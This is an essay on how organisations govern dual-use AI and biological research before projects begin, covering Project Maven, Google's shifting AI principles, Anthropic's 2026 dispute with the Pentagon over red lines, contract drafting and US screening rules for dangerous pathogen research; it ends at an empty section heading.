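# Governing dual-use AI research: how organisations settle disputes over harmful capabilities before projects begin

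## What the disputes are about and why to settle them early

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Biologists faced the problem well before AI researchers did, and US policy for the life sciences uses a narrower definition. According to the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the record of an international workshop, the policy covers experiments on listed pathogens and toxins that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply "to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture or national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition, because almost any result could contribute to some harm through enough intermediate steps.

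Eaves (2018) observed in *Tech workers revolt* that people who joined a firm like Raytheon used to know they would be building war machines, but that cloud computing and AI have blurred what a weapon is and who makes one. A dual-use project at an AI company or university may be research or a contract, and the people working on it may have joined the organisation to do something quite different.

Such projects come in at least four kinds. Capability research gives a system a new ability. A tool that finds software flaws helps a maintainer patch them and an intruder exploit them, and a model that designs proteins for medicines might also design toxins. Testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen. Its purpose is protective, but the testers have to write the harmful tasks, and they end up with a record of what works. Publication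 or release comes after the research is done, when the organisation must decide whether to put out the paper, the code or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), knowing that nobody can recall them afterwards. Contracts with military or police customers may involve quite ordinary technology, and the whole dispute may be about what the customer will do with it.

### Project Maven

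A contract of that last sort divided Google in 2018. Project Maven was the Pentagon's first major effort to get AI from technology companies. According to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon sought bids for machine learning that would help analysts review imagery from 1,100 military drones to better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google won the eighteen-month contract in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept describes as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Executives downplayed the contract to staff as a $9 million job while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year.

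Many employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, had drawn attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's site, and press reports followed in March. In April employees published a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018). They asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that more than 3,000 people had signed by early April and more than 4,000 by June, and that at least a dozen resigned. Google called the work "non-offensive". According to an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights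 Resource Centre's *The business of war*, a spokesman also complained that most of the signatures dated from before the company had had a chance to explain. That defence is odd, because the contract was by then about half a year old.

On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She made no promise about other military AI contracts. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a Google vice-president, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. The data-analysis company Palantir later won a five-year contract to extend the Maven system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were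 using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The protest changed what Google did but did not keep the tool from the military, which the letter had never asked for.

In September 2017, Google had no settled policy on military uses of machine learning. When the news broke, a spokesperson said the company was drafting "policies and safeguards". Staff expected an update within weeks but were still waiting in May (Gizmodo, 2018). One employee told Gizmodo that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract." The press accounts mention no standing group that examined the contract before Google signed it, and no official to whom employees could object and expect an answer by a set date. Employees instead petitioned, went to the newspapers and resigned. Google wrote its AI principles and set up internal review programmes only afterwards.

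### Facts, values and authority

The people arguing over Maven disagreed about several things at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

Some of the disagreement was about how likely harm was and whether a refusal would prevent it. These were factual questions, though nobody had the answers in 2018. Greene assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The letter's signatories replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to assist in those tasks. Google also maintained that it was supplying only open-source software, which would mean that the Pentagon could use the technology whether or not Google took part.

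Other objections were about values. Some of the employees who resigned believed that humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work, and some thought Google should do no military work at all. Google's spokesperson said that flagging images for human review was "intended to save lives". Someone could accept that claim and every technical assurance Greene gave and still think the use unacceptable, because a lower error rate doesn't address an objection to military work itself.

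Disputes about authority concern who gets to decide. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. In August a federal judge permanently blocked that designation as illegal and without basis, according to Prior (2026), in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*. Even if the two sides had agreed on every risk estimate, they could still have fought over whether the seller or the government sets the limits on lawful use. Google accepted the Pentagon's wording, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at its AI unit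 DeepMind, objected publicly that the company "can't veto usage".

A procedure helps most with disputes about authority, at least inside one organisation. Before anyone has a project at stake, the organisation can write down who decides, who may overrule them and on what grounds. To bind an outside customer, it needs contract terms, and weak ones achieve little. Google's 2026 agreement states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

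When a dispute is about facts, a procedure can help without supplying the answer. It can set who must gather which evidence, by when, and what happens if the evidence stays thin. Some facts will remain out of reach. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that one of their arguments was that the company cannot monitor how its models are used on classified networks with no outside connection. If they are right, no review after the deal was signed could establish whether the customer was keeping to the stated limits.

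A procedure can keep disagreements about values orderly but not resolve them. Leadership can adopt a rule, and staff can learn it before they join a project and record their dissent, but no vote or signature shows that a pacifist is mistaken. Identifying these disagreements early still helps, because people often argue about probabilities when their real objection is about values. A reviewer can ask each side what finding would change its mind. If nothing would, more testing will not help, and someone with authority has to make the decision.

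### Why timing matters

A researcher who has only a proposal can easily drop a dataset or a partner. A year later, the same change means discarding work, and the people who did it will defend it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *ESR* for reviewing AI projects at Stanford University when researchers apply for a grant, "before researchers ossify any decisions" about data, models or evaluation. In their survey, 58% of the researchers who had been through the review felt that it had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports, and there was no comparison group reviewed later, so the survey is fair evidence that early review changes plans but weaker evidence that it works better than late review.

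Disputes are harder to settle once a contract is signed. Google decided in June 2018 to give up Maven but kept working on it until March 2019 because the contract ran until then. A contract also involves a second party with its own plans and lawyers.

Public positions also make disputes harder to settle. By the end of April 2018, Google had described the work to the press as "non-offensive", and thousands of its employees had signed a demand that it never build warfare technology. Neither statement leaves much room to distinguish, say, finding survivors from finding targets. Walker's email the following year did list search and rescue, cybersecurity and training among the military work that Google would still explore. A company can draw such distinctions more easily before its spokesmen and staff have taken public positions.

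Google repeated much the same sequence in 2026. Employees organised their letter when news of a likely deal leaked, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly said it was negotiating a contract or had signed one. This time employees had less leverage than in 2018, and leadership kept the deal.

Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the National Academies workshop that publication is the last chance to catch a dual-use problem, and that a problem reaching that stage is a sign that oversight failed earlier.

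A serious objection to early review is that it judges work whose effects nobody can yet foresee. A proposal may come to nothing, or its main use may be one that no reviewer mentioned. Reviewers who guess will sometimes stop useful research because of speculative harms, and sometimes approve a project that causes real ones. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge. A technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change.

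When reviewers know that little, their decisions depend heavily on what they presume. At the same workshop, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described a range of approaches, drawing on Robert Paarlberg's studies of policy on genetically modified food. Regulators who take a promotional approach presume that a technology is safe and call for special review only when there is a specific sign of hazard. Those who take a preventive approach presume it is dangerous until someone proves it safe. Case-by-case review lies between the two and starts from neither presumption. Charo noted that the regulator's choice of approach largely determines how quickly a technology comes into use.

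The worry applies most strongly to forecasts, but much of what an organisation can settle early is not a forecast. In 2017 Google could have decided whether to take on targeting work at all, and who would have to approve such a contract, without knowing that Maven would one day have 100,000 users. Its executives were already forecasting Maven's revenue. When a decision does depend on likely effects, it is sensible to treat the early judgement as provisional and review it once there are results. This takes more of the reviewers' time, and some of the hardening will have happened by the second review, but it is still better than a single verdict at the start or the end.

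### Why the usual ethics committee is not enough

Many universities already have a committee that reviews research before it starts, but in the United States, where it is called an institutional review board, harm to strangers from later uses of the results is mostly outside its remit. The boards exist to protect the people whom researchers study. They grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. The federal regulation that governs them, in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), directs that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it weighs risks. Much AI research never reaches a board, since, as Bernstein and colleagues explain, boards like Stanford's do not count the study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. But SACHRP, a committee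 that advises the US health department, found in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that boards regularly consider risks to people other than the subjects. It recommended that they do so within limits, while acknowledging complaints of "mission creep". It was mainly concerned with people whom the study itself exposes to risk, such as a trial participant's sexual partner, or communities that the findings might stigmatise. Some organisations take a wider view, including Microsoft, whose research ethics programme dates from 2013, but Bernstein and colleagues call this unfortunately rare.

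### The basic devices

An organisation that wants to cover harm to society therefore has to set up its own process, and most of these processes use the same few methods.

A *red line* is a use or activity that the organisation has ruled out in advance, whatever its benefits. The policy against warfare technology that Google's employees demanded would have been a red line. *Screening* is a quick first check to identify which projects need full review. Without it, harmless proposals would overwhelm the reviewers. A *review body*, which carries out the full review, is any standing group that examines projects for possible harm, whether it is called an ethics board, review committee or safety advisory group.

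An *approval gate* is a point that a project may not pass until a named person or group approves. Contract signing and model release are obvious places for one. If the people at a gate cannot agree, an *escalation path* takes the disagreement to a higher authority by a fixed route, with named people and time limits, so that an objection cannot be left unresolved, as the promised policy was at Google in the spring of 2018. An *override* is a decision by leadership to go ahead despite a review body's adverse finding. Leadership can do this only if the body's findings are advisory rather than binding.

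## Writing the rules before a project tests them

Reviewers need a standard to judge a project against. An organisation can write it as a red line, an if-then rule, or an instruction to weigh benefit against harm, and the form it chooses affects what people will still have to argue about later.

### Three forms of rule

Suppose a company plans a model that designs proteins. It could set a red line, such as never training a model to design toxins. It could adopt an *if-then rule*, which ties a decision to a *capability threshold*, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or review. For instance, if tests show that the model can help an untrained person make a toxin, then only vetted laboratories may use it. Or the company could use *case-by-case weighing* and promise only to compare each project's likely benefits with its likely harms, and to go ahead when the benefits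 are large enough.

A red line rules out every project it covers, so reviewers don't have to estimate probabilities, recruits can read the rule before they join, and the sales team knows which bids not to make. People can still dispute what the rule covers. For example, a drug company may want a model that recognises toxic proteins so that it can discard them, but someone else could use the same model to search for them. People who want the project will say the red line doesn't cover it, so a red line depends on how well its terms are defined. It may also block good uses that nobody had thought of when it was written.

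An if-then rule states in advance what a company will do if certain evidence appears. Colleagues who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous can still agree to the rule, because the sceptics expect that it will never apply. AI companies publish such rules in *safety frameworks*, policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. Colleagues can still disagree about which tests count, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what to do when the results are unclear. If the rules don't cover unclear results, the decision falls to whoever is keenest to release the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

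Capability thresholds are less useful for contracts because a customer can change how it uses software without the software becoming more capable. For example, software that detects people in drone footage could be used first to find survivors and later to find targets.

A rule that requires case-by-case weighing of benefits and harms specifies only the question reviewers must ask and, if it is well drafted, who answers it. It leaves open what counts as a benefit, how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe, and by how much the benefits must outweigh the harms. Its great advantage is that reviewers can use facts that nobody had when the rule was written. For example, a tool that finds software flaws may be well worth building for the software's maintainers but reckless to release to everyone, and a flat ban would rule out both. But a project's benefits usually come soon and go partly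 to the organisation, while the harms are uncertain and fall on people outside it. The estimates of both also tend to come from the team that wants to go ahead. Staff who object can rarely point to a breach, because almost any decision can be defended as a reasonable balance.

### Google's list and its replacement

Google has tried two of these forms. In June 2018, within a week of telling staff it would let the Maven contract lapse, it published AI principles that included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Another entry, on technologies likely to cause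 overall harm, was a weighing test, under which Google would go ahead despite a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and, as Nolan reports, removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website. Google now says it will develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In effect, Google kept the test of weighing benefits against risks and turned the prohibitions into factors to consider.

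James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave Google's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google's withdrawal from Maven gives this argument some support, since it left the work to other suppliers.

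Critics replied that Google had abandoned limits it had set for itself. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

Google's reasons explain why it wanted to work with the military, but not why it needed to remove the weapons entry, since the 2018 list already allowed other kinds of military work. The change let Google work in the areas it had ruled out.

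Maven shows how the two texts differ in practice. Under the 2018 list, an employee could have argued that picking out people and vehicles for drone analysts directly facilitates injury, and Google could have answered that the principal purpose was to flag images for human review. Facts about how the analysts used the output would have helped to settle that dispute over scope. Under the 2025 test, Google's statement that the work was "intended to save lives" would count as a benefit to weigh, and nobody outside the decision could show that Google had weighed it wrongly. When Google accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" wording in 2026, its employees had many objections but no longer had a published promise on weapons to hold the company to.

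Leadership can delete a red line, but the deletion is visible and has a date that staff and journalists can point to. The people who apply a weighing test, by contrast, can become more permissive without changing its wording.

An organisation can use all three forms. Red lines suit the few uses it would refuse under any circumstances. Thresholds suit dangers that depend on what a model can do, and weighing can cover the rest, which will be most projects. Before adopting a red line, leaders should ask whether they would keep it if their most powerful customer told them to drop it.

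### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic faced that demand over its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers contained both bans but was looser than its commercial policy, and it permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, with both bans in place.

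In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

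The weapons prohibition was therefore partly an if-then rule. A more reliable model would weaken the case for it, though Anthropic had not published how reliable a model would have to be. An act of Congress could weaken the case for the surveillance prohibition, but no test result could. Anyone who drafts a red line should record which kind of reason supports it, so that later reviewers know what would justify changing it. Anthropic made its own reasons less clear by also saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

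Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, though, the offer was a mistake. It would have replaced a fixed limit with one that a supplier had to reconsider case by case during a military operation, and it let Michael write that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Any exceptions should be written into the contract, where both sides can read them beforehand.

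On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

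### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing and had gone beyond the statute. The Pentagon's only rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model. On the morning after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing that "we are very close here". The ruling leaves the Pentagon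 free to buy from someone else. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this point as central.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader procurement law of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the majority said the Pentagon could not be expected to use systems "trapped in amber". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate"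 as requiring subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the Pentagon's terms or be labelled a threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The Pentagon had begun moving its classified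 AI work to other suppliers before the ruling, and by 11 September it was about to finish, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Leaders should work out that wider cost before they adopt a red line against a government customer, rather than for the first time three days before a deadline.

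### Who should decide lawful use

The government argues that voters choose the president and Congress, and the law already limits what soldiers and intelligence agencies may do, so a supplier that adds its own limits is making military policy without a mandate. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". The government also has a practical argument, which is that commanders need to know that a tool will work when they call on it. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon did not have to examine every contractor's possible uses of Claude one by one to see which were safe from interference.

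Amodei conceded much of this. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That is a good answer to the charge of seizing a veto, because a seller who states its terms beforehand and offers to leave isn't commanding anyone. He also argued that Anthropic knew how the model failed because it had trained and tested it. An official's finding that a use is lawful doesn't make the model reliable at it.

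Employees elsewhere disputed that the law already sets adequate limits. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. If so, "all lawful uses" includes mass surveillance, one of the two things Anthropic wanted to prevent. A DeepMind researcher said of mass surveillance that "we just don't have the laws or the regulations", and pointed out that nobody had trained or evaluated Google's general-purpose models for such work. Congress could pass such laws, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* described it as far from doing so. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

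The argument from elected authority is strong against a supplier that wants to approve operations as they happen. It is much weaker against limits that a supplier sets before anyone signs, because a customer that dislikes them can use another supplier, provided one offers different terms. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same terms, those terms would have worked like a law that no legislature passed, and Hegseth's complaint would have been strong. In 2026 the opposite happened, with OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepting similar wording.

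### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but published extracts and press reports suggest that those lines are not equally strong in the two companies' contracts.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract, which uses the phrase "should not". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses might undermine the assurances.

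The companies also differ over who controls the safety settings, meaning the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from doing certain things. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios, while Google agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request. On Bullock's reading, Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Control of these settings may matter more than the wording of the red lines. A model that refuses to compile dossiers on citizens limits the customer even under a weak contract, and Google has given up that protection.

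OpenAI controls its safety settings, so it can decide what the model will refuse. This is the closest thing to a veto in either deal, but OpenAI could hardly use it to stop a single operation.

OpenAI's terms drew protests too. At least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, so OpenAI was bargaining over its limits after it had signed.

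### Testing a clause

This sample clause closely resembles language in circulation: "The supplier's AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight." It sounds like a red line, and most employees would probably welcome it. A useful test is to consider how a salesperson with a quota or a commander in a hurry would read it.

Unless the rules define "autonomous weapon", it is unclear whether the term covers a ship's defences that can shoot down incoming missiles without human approval, or software that only ranks targets for a separate weapon to strike. "Appropriate human oversight" is even less clear, since it could describe an officer who approves a target every two seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", because an operator with less time than that may approve targets without evaluating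 them.

Alex Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), which he drafted while at DeepMind, is more careful than Anthropic's ban on "lethal" autonomous warfare. It requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgement about each engagement, and it rules out systems that work too fast, or produce too many recommendations, for anyone to do so. It exempts defences against incoming munitions. It also covers force that injures or incapacitates without killing, which Anthropic's ban could leave out.

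The words "should not" in the sample clause express a hope about how the AI will be used but impose no duty on anyone, so a customer who ignores them may have broken no promise. "The customer shall not use" creates an obligation, but it achieves little if the contract gives the supplier no remedy, or if another clause obliges the supplier to remove safeguards on request.

Google supplied Maven through an intermediary, and Claude reached the Pentagon partly through other companies' platforms. A promise signed by one company may not bind the next one in the chain. Turner extends the limits to any integration in which the supplier "knows or has substantial reason to believe" that the end user falls within scope, and requires the supplier to inquire. Agencies would also have to notify the supplier before passing its AI to another agency, which would trigger a new review.

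The contract needs to include the duty to inquire, because otherwise questions can be held against whoever asks them. An Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael still cited the question as a reason to fear that the company might disable its software. If the contract had provided for such questions, it would have been harder to treat this one as a sign of hostility.

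The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's military red lines "a purely contractual limit". The company could not view the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its policy by technical means. Turner would therefore require sensitive uses to run on the supplier's cloud, where the supplier could monitor them and suspend the service. Networks with no outside connection would get only models from which engineers had removed targeting and profiling abilities. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

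The Anthropic case shows a difficulty with this remedy. The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier could switch off its model during a war, and Anthropic's best defence before Judge Lin was that it had no way to do so. A supplier that can suspend service could enforce its red line, but it would also give the Pentagon a real reason to call it a risk. An auditor who has a security clearance but cannot switch the model off seems the better compromise, although an auditor can only report a breach after it happens.

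A stronger clause might read: "Neither the customer nor anyone to whom it supplies the AI shall use it to select and engage targets with force, lethal or otherwise, unless an identified person has judged each engagement on its facts. Defences against incoming munitions are exempt. The customer shall give an agreed auditor the records needed to verify compliance." A government that rejected Anthropic's shorter version is unlikely to sign this one. The draft is still useful because it lets negotiators see exactly what they are giving up with each concession.

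### The drone-swarm contest

Anthropic's red line on weapons faced a test in early 2026, when the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest during a dispute with the Pentagon. The contest sought technology to run autonomous drone swarms by voice command, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google withdrew from the same contest.

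The wording of the red line allows this, although it looks like hypocrisy. The red line excluded the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but not military drones, research on autonomy, or software that turns a commander's spoken order into flight paths. A swarm can steer itself while a person chooses every target, and the red line did not address that kind of autonomy. Turner's stricter draft would probably have allowed the entry too, since it exempts research that involves no live deployment against real targets.

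After the contest, another company could take a system that coordinates a swarm on a spoken command and add the one component it needs to choose targets too. A supplier whose red line covers only use can object to that last step if it hears about it, but its own staff remain free to build everything before it. An organisation that wants to stop earlier has to name the activities it prohibits, for example by ruling out work on weapons guidance as well as the use of its models in autonomous attacks. If it is willing to build swarm coordination but not targeting, it should tell its researchers so before they join the project, using this contest as an example of what the rule permits.

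## Deciding which projects need review

A red line only works if someone checks projects against it, and few organisations can check every project closely. Stanford reviews every proposal in one grant programme, but a company or university with hundreds of projects needs screening questions to select which ones get a full review. It has to decide what to ask, who answers, and which answers lead to a review. US biologists have worked under federal screening rules since 2012, and the government has rewritten those rules twice since 2024.

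### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The 2012 policy rested on two lists, which the National Academies set out in full. One named fifteen agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The other named seven effects that an experiment might have:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine without clinical or agricultural justification
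- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating a listed agent that had died out

A project came under the policy only if it matched both lists. Making the plague bacterium more transmissible would count, but doing the same to a coronavirus would not, because the list of agents contained no coronavirus.

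The principal investigator, who leads the project, first had to spot a match. The institution then reviewed the project's risks and benefits and, if necessary, drew up a plan to reduce the risks. The rules on institutions' duties took effect in September 2015, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC*. In 2017 the White House recommended that funding agencies also review work on enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential before paying for it. That category depends on what a pathogen might do, so it could include a coronavirus.

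In May 2024 the government combined these policies and lengthened the list of agents. According to the National Institutes of Health, which funds most of this research, the new list included every agent on the federal register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, all agents in the highest laboratory risk group and most in the next group down. Officials could add more by updating the guidance. The two-part test still applied to most projects. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, a project met the test only if it involved a listed agent and had a reasonably anticipated outcome such as increased transmissibility. A second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

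Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused dangerous research on pathogens and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. They took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, NIH suspended or terminated projects under a one-sentence definition, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

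### The 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It keeps the list of seven effects almost word for word, although the government describes the policy as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It replaces the list of fifteen agents, and the longer list of 2024, with any biological agent, provided that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These include harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

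The policy sorts projects into three groups. The first is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the government will not fund. This is work that could have those consequences and that seeks one of the seven effects, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it. The second is research that could have such an effect, which needs review. The third is everything else, which goes ahead under the ordinary rules, apart from separate restrictions on work abroad.

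The investigator decides which group a project belongs to before applying for money, and attests to the answer in writing. If the project might fall into either of the first two groups, the investigator works with the institution's review entity on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The review entity is a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If a funding agency is interested, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single national review body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the project may proceed. An investigator who later finds that the work may be of the prohibited kind must stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

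The difficult decision is whether a project is prohibited or reviewable. The policy explains "potential" as a likelihood that experts would call non-trivial, but does not define a "substantial" risk. Two careful investigators could therefore classify the same experiment differently, and the one who judged it prohibited would lose the funding.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities, so there is no record yet of how well the new screen works. Projects that NIH had already paused stay paused until the agency issues its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

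### Work done only on computers

US policy has placed few requirements on purely computational work. The 2012 policy applied to experiments with listed agents. The 2024 policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, put computer models under voluntary guidance. NIH's 2025 definition did not mention them. Under the 2026 policy, researchers may use federal money to develop biological models and software, and even to design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies if they then propose to make the agent. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's reading of the policy, makes the same distinction.

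There is a case for this, because a design on a computer cannot leak from a laboratory and infect anyone, and a rule covering all biological software would take in much harmless work. But the 2026 policy also counts dangerous information among the harms it is meant to prevent, and a computer model can supply such information to anyone who has a copy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the White House's own AI plan of July 2025 warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". For now, an interagency group will monitor the field.

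A team that trains a model to design proteins could therefore comply with every federal rule without anyone reviewing the model for misuse. Review would begin when a federally funded laboratory proposed to make one of the proteins. By then the team might have released the model, and whoever makes the protein might have no federal grant and so face no review. AI organisations have to write their own rule for when this work needs review.

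### A screening tool for funders

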